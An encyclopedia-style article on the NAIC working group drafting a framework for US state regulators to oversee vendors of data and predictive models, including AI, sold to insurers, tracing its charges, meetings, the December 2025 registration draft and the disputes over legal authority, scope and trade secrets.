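# The National Association of Insurance Commissioners' Third-Party Data and Models Working Group

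## Why regulators set up a group on outside data and models, 2023 to 2024

The Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group is a group of US state insurance regulators drafting a framework for overseeing the companies that sell data and predictive models, including artificial intelligence (AI), to insurers. It belongs to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states' chief insurance regulators write common standards. The "H" refers to its parent, the NAIC's Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology Committee. The group first met in March 2024 as a task force and became a working group a year later. It published its first draft framework in December 2025 and a narrower one in July 2026.

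### State regulation and the rate filing

The United States has no national regulator of insurance prices. Congress left insurance regulation largely to the states in the McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945, and each state has an insurance department led by an official usually called a commissioner. An insurer needs a license in every state where it sells. Most of a commissioner's power comes from that license. The department can examine the insurer, demand its documents, reject its prices, fine it and bar it from selling in the state.

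The NAIC can do none of this. Its members can agree on a model law, regulation or bulletin, but, as Locke Lord's *How Will the NAIC Regulate Third-Party Data and Models?* (2024) pointed out, such a text takes effect only when individual states act on it, and a state may amend it or decline to adopt it. The association has one stronger tool, accreditation, which requires state insurance departments to meet set standards, chiefly for supervising insurers' solvency. But Michael Conway, the Colorado commissioner who led the task force, told members in July 2024 that he did not expect its work to lead to an accreditation standard, according to the summer minutes in NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Task Force* (2024).

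State insurance departments see predictive models mostly in rate filings, the documents in which an insurer shows how it sets its prices. A filing for home or car insurance usually contains the proposed rates, the rules for applying them, and the loss data and actuarial reasoning behind them. State laws generally require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An excessive rate is unreasonably high for the coverage provided. An inadequate rate is too low to pay expected claims and expenses, which eventually endangers the insurer. Unfair discrimination means charging people differently when a difference in risk does not justify it, or on a ground that the law forbids. The department's analysts send the insurer questions about the filing, and the insurer answers them or amends the filing. Some states must approve new rates before they take effect, while others let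 the insurer start charging them and can object later.

Suppose an insurer charges one homeowner 40 percent more than another because of a wildfire score. To judge the surcharge, an analyst at the state insurance department needs to know what goes into the score and whether houses with high scores cost more in claims. The department can order an insurer to explain a score it built, but if the insurer bought the score, the information may be held by a company that has no insurance license, falls outside the commissioner's jurisdiction and treats the workings of its model as a trade secret. Regulators call such a product a black box, and the insurer may never have seen its workings either.

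Vendors' products vary. Verisk and Moody's RMS sell catastrophe models, computer simulations that estimate what hurricanes would cost the owners and insurers of a given set of buildings. Mondaq's *US NAIC Fall 2024 National Meeting Highlights* reported that FireBreak Risk, whose co-founder addressed the H Committee in late 2024, uses an AI engine to turn policyholders' photos and videos of their homes into property data. Milliman Appleseed, a subsidiary of the actuarial firm Milliman, submits rating factors, risk scores and loss costs (the part of a premium meant to pay claims) to state regulators.

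Conway said on 10 July 2024 that the task force was set up because commissioners have to be able to tell consumers and governors that insurers use data and models fairly, and cannot always do so when a vendor is involved. Predictive models were already having a large effect on whether people could find and afford homeowners insurance. Conway said a policy of trust but verify fails if regulators cannot verify what the vendor tells them. Wanchin Chou of Connecticut's insurance department added that states had limited capacity to review models. Insurers often spend 18 months and use many data scientists on one model, while the states' own resources had not grown, apart from a shared NAIC team that helps review rate models.

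### What the Model Bulletin asks about vendors

In December 2023, the NAIC adopted the Model Bulletin, a template notice that sets out how regulators expect insurers to use AI. The bulletin creates no new law and relies on existing statutes, such as those against unfair trade practices. David McMichael of the insurer Travelers told the H Committee that 24 states had adopted it by March 2025, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2025).

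Under the bulletin, each insurer should keep a written program for the responsible use of AI that also covers what it buys from others. NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Task Force 2024 Charges and Work Plan* (2024) reprints the vendor provisions. The insurer should have a due diligence process for assessing a vendor and its product, so that decisions made with the product meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer. "Where appropriate and available", its contracts should give it the right to audit the vendor or receive a qualified auditor's reports, and should require the vendor to cooperate when a regulator investigates the insurer's use of the product. The insurer should also exercise these rights. In an examination, the department can ask for the due diligence records, the contracts, any audit results, and documents on testing, including checks for drift (a model's loss of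 accuracy as conditions change).

A department relying on the bulletin can reach vendors only through insurers. It can see only as much of a vendor's model as the insurer's contract allows, and the phrase "where appropriate and available" leaves room for contracts with no audit right. The bulletin places no duty on vendors, so a vendor that refuses to cooperate does not breach it. The department can press the insurer, or reject its filing where the law allows, but the insurer then bears the consequences of a refusal it may have been unable to prevent. In its work plan, the task force included the open question of what should happen when an insurer cannot get the terms or information it needs.

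### Existing routes to the vendor

States do regulate some vendors directly. The oldest way is by licensing advisory organizations, companies that help insurers set rates by pooling data and calculating loss costs. Milliman Appleseed holds such licenses. Regulators examine the national organizations every five years. The organization's home state usually leads, other states take part, and the participating states certify a shared report. These examinations cover few vendors, however. Mayer Brown's *US NAIC Summer 2024 National Meeting Highlights* (2024) reported that eight national organizations were under examination and that regulators were considering eleven more.

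The work plan included the question of why more vendors do not hold this license, and described them as "reluctant". The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade group with nearly 1,500 member insurers, offered a different explanation, which was that many vendors probably do not meet the legal definition of an advisory organization, which differs from state to state. If that is right, persuasion will not get those vendors licensed, and a state that wants authority over them has to widen the definition or write a new category.

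Florida has gone furthest in vetting catastrophe models. In 1995, after Hurricane Andrew, its legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, whose twelve members include actuaries, a meteorologist, a statistician and a structural engineer. Donna Sirmons, of the state agency that houses the commission, explained its method at the task force's first meeting; the minutes and slides are in NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Task Force* (2024). A modeling company submits its model for review against published standards, 35 of them for hurricanes in the 2023 edition. A professional team then visits the company with full access to the data, documentation and source code, and works through 218 audit requirements. The commission votes on each standard, and a model must meet all of them to pass, though the company may appeal if it fails.

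Protecting vendors' trade secrets was the hard part, because Florida's open-meetings law treated any discussion of a model between two commissioners as a public meeting. They could not inspect a model together without exposing those secrets. In 2005 the legislature exempted trade secrets from the law, and the commission now reviews them in closed session and votes in public.

Florida did all this without making modeling companies apply for an insurance license. When insurers estimate hurricane losses in a rate filing, they must use methods and models that the commission has accepted, and may not adjust them. A modeling company that wants Florida business therefore has good reason to open its model to inspection. Seven hurricane models had passed by early 2024, including a public model built at Florida International University. At least one short-term model had not passed, because it was based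 on too few claims and had weak validation. The company withdrew it and replaced it with one based on the full historical record.

Sirmons thought the same general framework could work for wildfire or earthquake, but it is more doubtful that it could work for everything insurers buy. The commission has an annual budget of $1.65 million and had reviewed ten modeling organizations in 27 years. According to Locke Lord, a review takes eight to ten months. No other state has a similar process.

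In a second kind of review, an NAIC working group decides which vendors' catastrophe models insurers may use in the risk-based capital formula, which sets the capital an insurer should hold. The group lists these models in the formula's instructions. An insurer may use its own model if its home regulator approves.

Catastrophe models are also an imperfect precedent for ordinary pricing models. Chou and Tom Botsko of Ohio's department told the August meeting that catastrophe models deal with rare, very costly events, while the statistical models used for everyday rates deal with frequent, small ones. Regulators reviewing catastrophe models look mainly at how the vendor governs its data and how the insurer applies the model. When they review the statistical models, they look more at the statistical assumptions and whether the data can support them.

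### The charges and the work plan

The NAIC's full membership adopted two charges for the new task force at its 2023 Fall National Meeting, where it also adopted the Model Bulletin. The first was to develop a framework for regulators to oversee the data and predictive models that insurers get from outside companies. The second was to monitor what states, the federal government and other countries were doing about vendors, and to recommend to the H Committee how to respond.

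The task force held its first meeting in Phoenix on 16 March 2024, with Conway as chair and Michael Yaworsky, Florida's commissioner, as vice chair. Both their states had their own methods to offer. Conway planned a year of fact-finding and a year of drafting, and left open whether the result would be a bulletin, guidance, a regulation or an act.

Under the work plan, dated 5 April 2024, any framework would make clear that insurers remain "ultimately responsible" for obeying insurance law when they use a vendor's data or models. The plan left open what additional duties vendors might have. It listed questions about whether regulators should use licensing, certification, independent audit reports or warranties in contracts, and whether they could review and approve models before insurers use them. It also listed whether the rules should be the same for all lines of insurance or stricter where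 consumers have more at stake, and whether the departments had enough staff.

Comments were due by 6 May. The American InsurTech Council, which represents the insurance technology industry, asked which industry failures only a new framework could fix, and NAMIC asked the regulators to name the problem publicly before solving it. These were reasonable requests, because Conway's case was based on what regulators could not check, and the July minutes record no example of a vendor's model that had produced an unlawful price. But regulators who cannot examine a model would struggle to find such an example, so the lack of one proves little either way.

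The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of health insurers, suggested dividing the duties between insurers and model developers. It said that only the insurer deals with consumers and can tell them how it uses a model, and that only the developer can answer for work that requires the source code. Eight consumer representatives asked whether a person misidentified by a model would have to pursue both the insurer and the developer, and whether the insurer was ultimately responsible for correcting the error.

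### The 2024 meetings

When the task force discussed the comments on 10 July, Peter Kochenburger of Southern University Law Center, one of those consumer representatives, said that regulators needed jurisdiction over vendors, or at least some way to evaluate their data and models. Charles Hale and Commissioner Mark Fowler of Alabama raised more practical problems. One vendor files its rate models directly in the states' electronic filing system, while another leaves each insurer to submit the vendor's model for its own use. Sometimes a vendor's output is only an input to the insurer's model. The members adopted the work plan unanimously in an electronic vote that closed on 19 July.

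On 30 July Conway said that the task force had still to decide whether to regulate vendors at all, and if so whether to match the scrutiny to the risk. Members heard three ways of doing that:

- In solvency supervision, regulators rank insurers by priority and examine the weakest most closely. The insurer's home state leads, and others defer to it.
- In market conduct work, which concerns how insurers treat customers, states mostly do not defer to one another. Analysts screen the market and look harder at companies that stand out. Jo LeDuc of Missouri would leave vendor contracts to the most detailed stage of that analysis.
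- Colorado, under a 2021 law, requires insurers to govern their use of outside consumer data and to test whether the results discriminate unfairly. The insurer answers for vendors' products too, and must produce any documents the state needs.

Jason Lapham, who presented the Colorado rules, called them "trust but verify". Three weeks earlier, Conway had found that approach inadequate for vendors. The two positions are compatible, because testing outcomes can show a regulator that a purchased model treats some group worse without anyone examining the model itself. Finding out why, or checking the vendor's claims about the model, still depends on what information the insurer can get from the vendor.

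After the August session on examinations and catastrophe models, Conway reduced the task to deciding which types of model carry enough risk to need closer regulation, and then what that regulation should be. In September the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority described how European supervisors review the internal models that insurers use under Solvency II, the European Union's solvency rules.

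Under the work plan, members were to settle the general idea of a framework at the Fall National Meeting so that drafting could start in 2025. The American InsurTech Council had called that schedule extremely ambitious, and the work fell behind. On 18 November, the task force heard about current state solutions and NAMIC's recommendations. It then left its staff to gather members' opinions on the scope of the work, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2024). The two steps were still proposals and would go ahead only if members agreed.

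On 26 March 2025, the H Committee voted unanimously to convert the task force into a working group. Barbara Richardson of Arizona, the committee's chair, said that the NAIC was making similar changes to several groups and that the work would not change and remained a priority. Yaworsky thought a working group suited such a technical subject. Lapham replaced Conway as chair, and Florida kept the vice chair. NAIC's *2025 Membership* (2025) lists Nicole Crockett as vice chair by November. Conway told the committee that the group would meet again once it had discussed the results of a survey of regulators' views on its work.

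## Defining a vendor and drafting mandatory registration, 2025

The working group resumed public meetings on 22 May 2025, when Lapham reported the results of the survey of regulators. State departments believed they had broad authority in this area and were waiting for NAIC guidance, according to the summer meeting papers in NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2025). They had concentrated on property and casualty pricing and underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms), mainly for individuals. They had also looked at licensed advisory organizations, insurers' finances, and accelerated underwriting, in which life insurers approve some applicants without a medical exam. One state cited a regulation on third-party data. The others relied on bulletins, filing rules and general statutes such as those on unfair trade practices, which mostly bind insurers.

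Lapham named three problems for a framework to solve. Regulators could not assess whether insurers used data and models fairly, including by verifying a model's outputs and looking for unfair discrimination. They had little oversight of how vendors' data and models were tested, controlled and monitored. They also could not determine whether rates built on a vendor's product were excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, asked to see the survey questions, but Lapham said the survey was for regulators only, so outsiders could not tell how many departments had encountered each problem.

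In August Lapham described a Colorado case, which is recorded in the fall meeting papers in NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2025). The department had asked a large vendor for customary information and had not received it. Regulators drafted a bulletin telling insurers that they could no longer use the vendor, and the information arrived soon afterward, so the state did not need to adopt the bulletin. Lapham said that regulators rarely had trouble getting information from insurers about their own models but often had trouble with vendors' models. The case supports that complaint but is weaker evidence for a new law, because Colorado got the information without one, by threatening to bar insurers from using the vendor. A ban would have hurt every insurer using the product.

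### Who counts as a vendor

In May, Lapham started by defining a third party very broadly, as any source other than the insurer and the insured. Over the summer, members and trade groups repeatedly identified companies that the definition might cover unintentionally. Lauren Pachman, speaking for independent insurance agents, asked whether agents would count. J.P. Wieske of the American InsurTech Council mentioned worries that cybersecurity law could apply to the janitorial firms insurers hire. In August, Lindsey Klarkowski of NAMIC asked whether regulators wanted jurisdiction over Google, Amazon Web Services and ChatGPT. Weston Trexler of Idaho said the wording then under discussion seemed to cover a company that only stored and returned an insurer's data.

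Members unanimously adopted two working definitions, with one abstention, in an electronic vote that closed on 26 September. A "third party" is any organization, independent of government and not a licensee, that works with an insurer to supply data, models or model outputs for pricing, underwriting, claims, marketing or fraud detection. A "licensee" is an insurer, producer (an agent or broker), advisory or rating organization, third-party administrator or similar business that needs state authorization for its insurance work and that the insurance department can examine. Lapham expected both definitions to change as the framework developed.

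The exclusion of licensees followed a request from AHIP, a health insurers' trade group. Verisk, which holds advisory organization licenses, had also worried about facing two sets of rules. But license requirements vary by state, so a company licensed as an advisory organization in Virginia but not in Nevada would be a vendor only in Nevada. Lapham acknowledged in October that each state would have to decide whether to move its advisory organizations into the new category.

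The debate over public records was longer. Steve Clarke of Verisk asked whether the framework should cover companies that simply pass on government data, such as driving records. Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada answered with the example of a vendor that had compiled traffic violations from several states without applying each state's law on which violations an insurer may charge for. An insurer using that list could raise a driver's price for something Nevada does not count. The September definition excludes government agencies but, read literally, includes a private company that resells their records. Lapham was less clear in October, when he gave providers of motor vehicle records as an example of the excluded government-related entities.

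The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), a trade group, wanted companies under common ownership with an insurer to be treated differently because the parent already controls them. Pennsylvania's proposed definition excluded these affiliates. The adopted definition does not mention them, so an unlicensed modeling company in an insurance group appears to count as a vendor.

UnitedHealth Group preferred the definition in the Model Bulletin. *NAIC Updates* (2025), from the national organization of life and health insurance guaranty associations (NOLHGA), noted that this definition covers any organization, other than the insurer, that provides AI-related resources. The working group's definition is more detailed and applies whether or not AI is involved. Lapham said the group's charges extended to models in general, and Stolyarov pointed out that some predictive models, such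 as linear regression, are not necessarily AI. The group did not define "data" or "model".

To limit the work, Crockett, the vice chair, suggested in August that the group concentrate on the riskiest insurer functions and rely more on insurers' own due diligence for the rest. Her discussion list contained pricing, underwriting, claims and fraud detection. Verisk thought the use of vendors in fraud investigations raised little concern, but the September definition kept fraud detection and added marketing. It did not cover functions such as human resources.

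### Registration or a license

On 29 October Lapham said the framework's main goal was to give regulators access to vendors' data and models. Better governance, more accurate data and better communication between vendors and insurers were secondary goals. The group might leave vendors' financial health for later.

He gave three guiding principles. Under risk proportionality, a vendor would face more oversight if its product mattered more to insurers' work and to consumers. Transparency with safeguards would give insurers and regulators enough information to judge a product while protecting the parties' interests. Accountability would leave ultimate responsibility with insurers, as in the 2024 work plan.

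The group had not yet chosen between registration and licensing. Lapham thought registration could work, but asked whether it would give regulators the authority to get information on time. A license might be more robust but might demand more than the group's goals required. He also raised a middle option, a license that would authorize a company to serve insurers without the requirements that apply to other licensees.

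Christian Citarella of New Hampshire described an existing alternative. His state lets unlicensed vendors submit models in SERFF, the states' electronic filing system, and insurers can refer to those models in their own rate filings. Vendors seemed to value the approval, but Citarella doubted that regulators had reviewed, or could review, how data was collected and processed well enough. Nevada has a similar process for pricing and underwriting models, but not for models used only in claims or fraud detection. If a vendor does not file in Nevada, the insurer has to submit the documentation.

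Scott Harrison of the American InsurTech Council asked why this was not enough, and whether states could already refuse property and casualty pricing models. Lapham agreed that they could, but he called the filing route ad hoc and said the framework was meant to get the information for reviews more efficiently. Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania said that if vendors filed every model, regulators would not have time to review them. The December draft combined registration of companies with filing of only selected models, which would address both concerns.

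Lapham planned to have all vendors in scope register while the group wrote detailed rules for one or a few functions at a time. Members thought property and casualty pricing and underwriting might come first. The difficulty with vendors was most evident in property and casualty rate filings, and NOLHGA explained that most states already review those prices as a core function and have experience with the models. In major medical insurance, the pressing questions were more likely to concern prior authorization and utilization management, which insurers use to decide whether to cover a treatment.

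### What the December 2025 draft required

Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote the first draft. Lapham presented it on 9 December, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2025). The draft applied to property and casualty, health and life insurance at once, without the phasing discussed in October.

NAIC's draft *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025) required vendors to register before a licensed insurer could use their data or models in a function with "direct consumer impact". The draft did not define that phrase, but gave pricing, underwriting, claims, utilization reviews, marketing and fraud detection as examples. It also repeated the September definition of a third party, which omits utilization reviews. A company that sold tools only for utilization reviews would be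 within the draft's stated scope but perhaps outside its definition of a vendor.

A vendor would begin by naming its legal entity, owners and responsible officers, and listing the states where insurers used its products or regulators were reviewing them. It would also submit its governance documents and agree to give regulators access to further records. Its status would then be "Applied". The status would change to "Applied with governance approval" if reviewers approved the governance program, and to "Registered" when the state accepted both the registration and that approval. The drafters left a blank for who would judge the governance program, and the options included a single state, a lead regulator and a committee. They also left open whether vendors would register with each state or in a national database. They promised sufficient time for registration but set no deadline for a department's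 decision.

Lapham said the drafters had chosen registration over full licensing because licensing involves extensive reporting and periodic examinations. The registration still worked like a license in that insurers could not use a vendor's product in the listed functions until the state had accepted the vendor.

The draft treated models and data separately, and its rules for data were thinner.

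| | Model vendors | Data vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Governance documents | Standards for development and testing, controls on data sources, validation, monitoring, management of changes, internal roles, correction of defects | Controls on data sources, internal roles, correction of missing or incomplete data |
| Records on request | Model documentation, input and output specifications, validation and performance results, any bias tests, change logs | Data documentation, validation and performance results, any bias tests, change logs |
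| Stated consequence of refusing access | The state may bar insurers from using the model | None |
| Possible results of reviewing a filing | Approval, conditional use or disapproval | None listed, though the summary reserves a power to disapprove data |

Regulators could also request other information reasonably necessary for their evaluation. The draft's wording, "any bias tests", meant that a vendor would have to hand over results it had, but the draft did not itself require it to run such tests. The full governance requirements were still "to be developed". The executive summary called on vendors to disclose how they use data and to let people see and correct their records, but the body of the draft contained no procedure for this. Stolyarov had asked in October for a process for consumers to challenge a vendor's data.

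Registration covered the vendor as a company, but a state could also require a separate filing for a particular model. Its reasons could include possible harm to consumers, a novel or opaque method, weak governance, complaints, emerging risks, or the need to check compliance with rating and trade practice laws. The vendor would describe the model's purpose, method, inputs and outputs, including any sensitive attributes or likely proxies for them. It would also explain what mainly drives the predictions and how insurers can interpret them. The department could assess the model's accuracy, fairness and fitness for its intended use.

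This would let a department question the seller of a wildfire score directly instead of working through each insurer that uses it. The draft did not clearly replace the insurer's own filing. At a meeting on 26 February 2026, recorded in NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026), Sandra Darby of Maine worried that the draft did not make clear that states would still require vendors' models to be filed and approved before use.

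Each year a vendor would renew its registration, and a senior officer would send every state department an attestation that the vendor's governance program was in place and effective, covered all relevant models or data, and complied with the state's insurance laws and the governance requirements still to come. Vendors would also have to report material changes to a model or dataset, including its retirement. The draft did not define "material" or set a deadline for reporting changes. If concerns arose, regulators could ask for more information or carry out a targeted review.

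Vendors' trade secrets and other confidential filings would get the same protection as insurers' filings. The draft made vendors responsible for the integrity of their data and for the accuracy and reliability of their models' outputs, while insurers stayed "ultimately accountable for all outcomes". An insurer would still have to check that a model suited its customers, test and monitor it, and make sure purchased data was accurate and complete enough. It would also have to obey the laws on pricing and discrimination and secure access to the necessary information by contract. The main sanction was to bar a product, in which case the vendor would lose sales and its insurer customers would have to find a replacement. The draft contained no fines for vendors.

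### The legal authority each part would need

The draft did not specify whether it would become a model law, a regulation or a bulletin, and it acknowledged that regulators would have only limited jurisdiction over vendors. Regulators described the gaps in letters collected with the American Council of Life Insurers' submission, *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (2026).

Citarella wrote that compulsory registration would probably need new legislation or rules, because it would give a department authority over vendors independent of its authority over the insurers they serve. The same reasoning applies to the other duties placed directly on vendors, including the annual attestation, the notices of changes and the agreement to open records. Without such a law or rule, a department could request these things but would have little basis for penalizing a vendor that refused.

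States have more power to keep a model out of insurers' prices than out of their claims handling or marketing. Nebraska's prior-approval rate law, which NAMIC quoted in its letter, lets the insurance director demand missing information and treat a filing as withdrawn if the filer does not supply it within 90 days. A department can use such a law against an insurer's filing even when the vendor holds the information. For claims and marketing models, there is often no comparable filing to reject, so a state would have to use its powers over the insurer's conduct or obtain a new power to bar the model.

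Whether vendors can file directly depends on the state. New Hampshire and Nevada already accept direct filings. Virginia's code does not allow them unless the vendor is licensed as a rate service organization, according to Jessica Baggarley of the state's Bureau of Insurance. The NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026) acknowledged that some states cannot approve a vendor's filing separately because they may evaluate only an insurer's rates.

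Keeping vendors' information confidential may also require legislation. Julie Lederer, an actuary at Missouri's department, could not identify a clear legal basis for doing so in that state. Without one, the documents might become public under the state's public records law, and vendors would have reason to withhold the most valuable ones.

The insurers' duties would need the least new law, since insurers are already responsible for their prices and conduct. But APCIA objected that many insurers had no existing legal duty to test vendors' models themselves or to secure regulators' access by contract. Maryland's department wanted the draft to state more clearly that a state could sanction an insurer when its vendor was late with data or an attestation. Regulators could enforce that penalty under their authority over insurers, but, as under the Model Bulletin, the insurer would be penalized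 for the vendor's failure.

### Questions at the December meeting

Regulators raised narrower questions on 9 December. McKenney relayed a suggestion from Wanchin Chou of Connecticut to set a due date for the attestation, perhaps when insurers file their financial statements. McKenney also noted that some vendors sell data without models, and that regulators might need to examine the accuracy and governance of that data. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* reported that regulators acknowledged they might exempt some vendors from registration.

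Industry and other outside participants asked whether one state's approval could count in others, and whether states without the expertise to review models could defer to those that had it. They also asked for definitions of terms such as "fairness", a possible role for outside auditors, and a single filing point to keep costs low for start-ups. Some questioned whether the framework needed to go beyond pricing and underwriting for homes and personal cars.

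Members opened a 60-day comment period ending on 6 February 2026. Mary Block of Vermont asked for proposals on how to move forward, not just edits to the text, and especially for ways to make registration efficient across the states.

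## Insurers and vendors dispute who should answer for a model, early 2026

Lapham said on a 26 February 2026 call that the working group had received letters from 23 parties about the December 2025 draft, according to NAIC minutes. Seven associations of insurers wrote, as did companies that sell data or technology to insurers, including Verisk, LexisNexis Risk Solutions, Microsoft and the model vendor ZestyAI. Letters also came from actuaries on the NAIC's staff and at the Missouri and New Hampshire insurance departments, and from the actuarial firm Milliman. Twenty-five consumer representatives signed a joint letter.

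Among the insurers' associations, ACLI, which represents life insurers, called compulsory registration unnecessary, and APCIA said few recent proposals had caused its members so much concern. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association took a milder position, asking that registration requirements match risk and that vendors tell insurers more.

### What the insurer knows and what the vendor knows

The draft's rule that insurers answer for their own compliance had wide support. The argument for it is that an insurer decides whether to buy a product such as a wildfire score, which customers to apply it to and how much a high score adds to the premium. The insurer also holds the license and files the rates, so a state can fine it or reject its prices.

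Vendors may know little about how insurers use their models. Microsoft wrote that its Azure Foundry service offers more than 11,000 models, and that the provider of a general-purpose model does not know which customers use it for pricing or underwriting. Julie Lederer of Missouri asked whether vendors in general always know how insurers use their products. Whether a model breaks insurance laws often depends on how an insurer uses it, so her question pointed to a problem in the draft, which would require a vendor's officer to attest each year that the vendor's governance program complied with those laws in every state.

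The insurer may not know how the vendor built the score. The vendor chose the training data, ran the tests and decides when to change the model. Sam Kloese, an actuary who reviews rate models for the NAIC, gave the example of a "refresh", in which a company updates a model with new data but keeps its variables. Insurers generally file every refresh with regulators, but some vendors were unsure whether they had to file theirs. A refresh can change a customer's score, and therefore the price, without any decision by the insurer. APCIA said many vendors rely on underlying technology that they do not control or cannot fully document, so even the vendor may be unable to explain the model fully.

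Holding the insurer fully responsible can still work if the insurer can get the information by contract. Microsoft proposed that regulators require insurers to keep a register of their model vendors, obtain audit rights, and secure commitments that let regulators examine vendors through the insurer. It said it already accepts such terms. But an insurer needs bargaining power to get them, and ACLI noted that smaller insurers have less leverage over vendors. On the February call, however, Erica Everson of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute said that a vendor in the car claims market had told the Federal Trade Commission during a 2003 merger investigation that insurers had great economic power over it. A company that wants to merge has reason to play down its own power, though, and the statement is more than twenty years old.

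An insurer that is liable for a model it cannot inspect has a reason to test whether the results treat some customers unfairly, or to refuse to buy the model. Holding the insurer fully responsible also shows customers and regulators whom to pursue, but it does much less to help them find out what went wrong inside the model. Penalizing the insurer does not produce the vendor's records, and in the Colorado case that Lapham described in 2025, a large vendor had withheld information even from the state.

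Christian Citarella of New Hampshire worried that registering vendors might make insurers seem less responsible for the products they sell. The Committee of Annuity Insurers, a coalition of 33 life insurance companies, asked that insurers be able to rely on a regulator's approval instead of repeating the checks themselves. AHIP, another insurers' group, suggested letting insurers use vendors on an approved list "without further review". An insurer accused of unfair discrimination could then reply that the state had approved its vendor.

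Lapham said on 26 February that registration would not relieve insurers of any of their duties. Whether this would hold in practice depends on what the regulator approves. Approving a vendor's governance program does not establish whether a score suits a particular insurer's customers. If the regulator approves the model itself, as the draft also allowed, it comes closer to doing the insurer's job. Maryland's department asked whether it would have to analyze the same model twice, once for the vendor and once for the insurer, or split the review. It also asked who would decide what belonged in each filing if the review were split.

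The most sensible way to divide responsibility would be by what each company knows, as the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association had suggested in 2024. The vendor would answer for the model's training data, testing and changes, and the insurer for choosing the model, applying it and checking the results. In its new letter, the association wanted vendors to give insurers standardized disclosures, such as "model cards" that summarize a model, and to tell them when regulators had raised concerns. Insurers would remain accountable for compliance.

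### Legal authority and the case for a voluntary scheme

ACLI knew of no insurance code that allowed a state to create a registration regime for vendors. APCIA and NAMIC also asked what legal authority the group was relying on. LexisNexis agreed that the authority was missing but wanted the NAIC to supply it through uniform statutory language, which would replace the states' differing rules on direct filing. New Hampshire's regulators wanted the group to stick to guidelines rather than model laws, because they were confident that they could already review vendors' models through insurers.

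Microsoft overstated the case when it wrote that no financial regulator anywhere supervised technology providers in the way the draft proposed. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, financial supervisors directly oversee technology suppliers they designate as critical, though the act does not set up a register of model vendors.

Several parties proposed a voluntary scheme. Under ACLI's proposal, vendors could seek registration as recognition of their AI policies. Individual models would not be reviewed, and insurers could still hire unregistered vendors. The Committee of Annuity Insurers wanted states to honor registrations granted by other states. AHIP's version put more pressure on vendors, because insurers that used unlisted vendors would face closer scrutiny.

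The consumer representatives wanted the draft to go further and require every vendor doing business with an insurer to register in a single NAIC database, regardless of the vendor's size or how the insurer used the product. They argued that when an insurer signs a contract, neither side may know all the eventual uses. Regulators would still review only uses with a direct impact on consumers. Eric Ellsworth, one of the signatories, said on the February call that a simple mandatory form would resemble the paperwork companies already complete for new clients.

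Members debated whether a registry should be voluntary or mandatory in San Diego on 23 March but reached no decision, according to NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee March 25, 2026, Minutes* (2026). Some favored a voluntary registry because it would need no legislation and could start sooner. States could still push vendors to join by declining to approve rate filings that relied on unregistered vendors, and several said they already did this informally. Others preferred a mandatory one because past voluntary approaches had proved incomplete.

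Refusing those filings would make registration nearly compulsory for vendors of pricing models, much as Florida's rules bring hurricane modelers before its commission. The effect would be smaller in states where insurers can use new rates without prior approval. Refusals would also support APCIA's complaint that vendors could treat the requirements as optional while insurers lost the use of the models.

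### Which companies and products to cover

Many letters objected that the draft was too broad. One APCIA member thought that even a free internet search might be covered. Microsoft wanted to exclude providers of general-purpose models unless they had created or co-developed a model for one of the listed insurance uses, and AHIP asked for a similar exemption for products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The exclusion makes sense where the provider doesn't know how its model is being used, but it would leave a gap, because a start-up that built an underwriting tool on a general-purpose model would have to register and might be unable to explain the part it bought.

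ACLI, NAMIC and LexisNexis wanted to leave out data vendors. NAMIC argued that the working group had identified a problem only with pricing and underwriting models. LexisNexis, which supplies information to insurers, said that the term "data" was extremely broad and that the draft would require filings beyond what insurers now submit. Verisk again asked for an exemption for companies that pass on government records unchanged. Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada again replied with the example of the misused driving violations, which would cause even a sound model to produce the wrong price.

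The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association proposed defining "model" as an AI system that generates original output. That definition would exclude traditional statistical and actuarial methods, and therefore many of the pricing models that regulators see in rate filings.

Other organizations wanted exemptions for themselves. MIB, which gives life insurers underwriting information from other insurers, pointed out that it is a consumer reporting agency under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. The act requires such agencies to follow procedures for accuracy and, in general, to investigate a consumer's dispute within 30 days. MIB was right that the federal rules were stronger on this point, since the draft said only that vendors should let people correct their records. But insurers can still use accurate records to set prices that discriminate unfairly, which the act's accuracy rules do not address.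 The National Insurance Crime Bureau, a nonprofit that analyzes suspected fraud, warned that merely confirming it held a record could alert a suspect.

On the February call, Ellsworth and Everson opposed narrowing the framework to pricing and underwriting. Ellsworth said that these functions mattered more in property and casualty insurance than in health insurance, and that bad data bought for marketing could cause large problems before anyone noticed. Everson was concerned about the software insurers use to value car claims, because when consumers complained, regulators told them they had no mandate to investigate it. Lapham agreed that regulators were especially concerned about automated tools in health insurers' utilization reviews.

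### Trade secrets

Milliman argued that vendors need more protection for their secrets than insurers do, because a vendor's models are usually its most valuable asset, while an insurer whose secrets leak can still underwrite. Milliman also warned that a department without its own experts might have a model reviewed by a consulting firm that competes with the vendor. Microsoft wanted to withhold model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and full training datasets, and said regulators could judge the risks without them.

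Verisk asked the drafters to promise vendors at least the confidentiality protection that insurers receive, even in states whose laws don't provide it. An NAIC framework cannot override a state's public records law, so the promise might not hold in states without that statutory protection.

There is some evidence that vendors will accept regulation in return for confidentiality. Virginia's Bureau of Insurance wrote that the vendors that seek the license required to file directly in the state are most often those that want their filings kept confidential.

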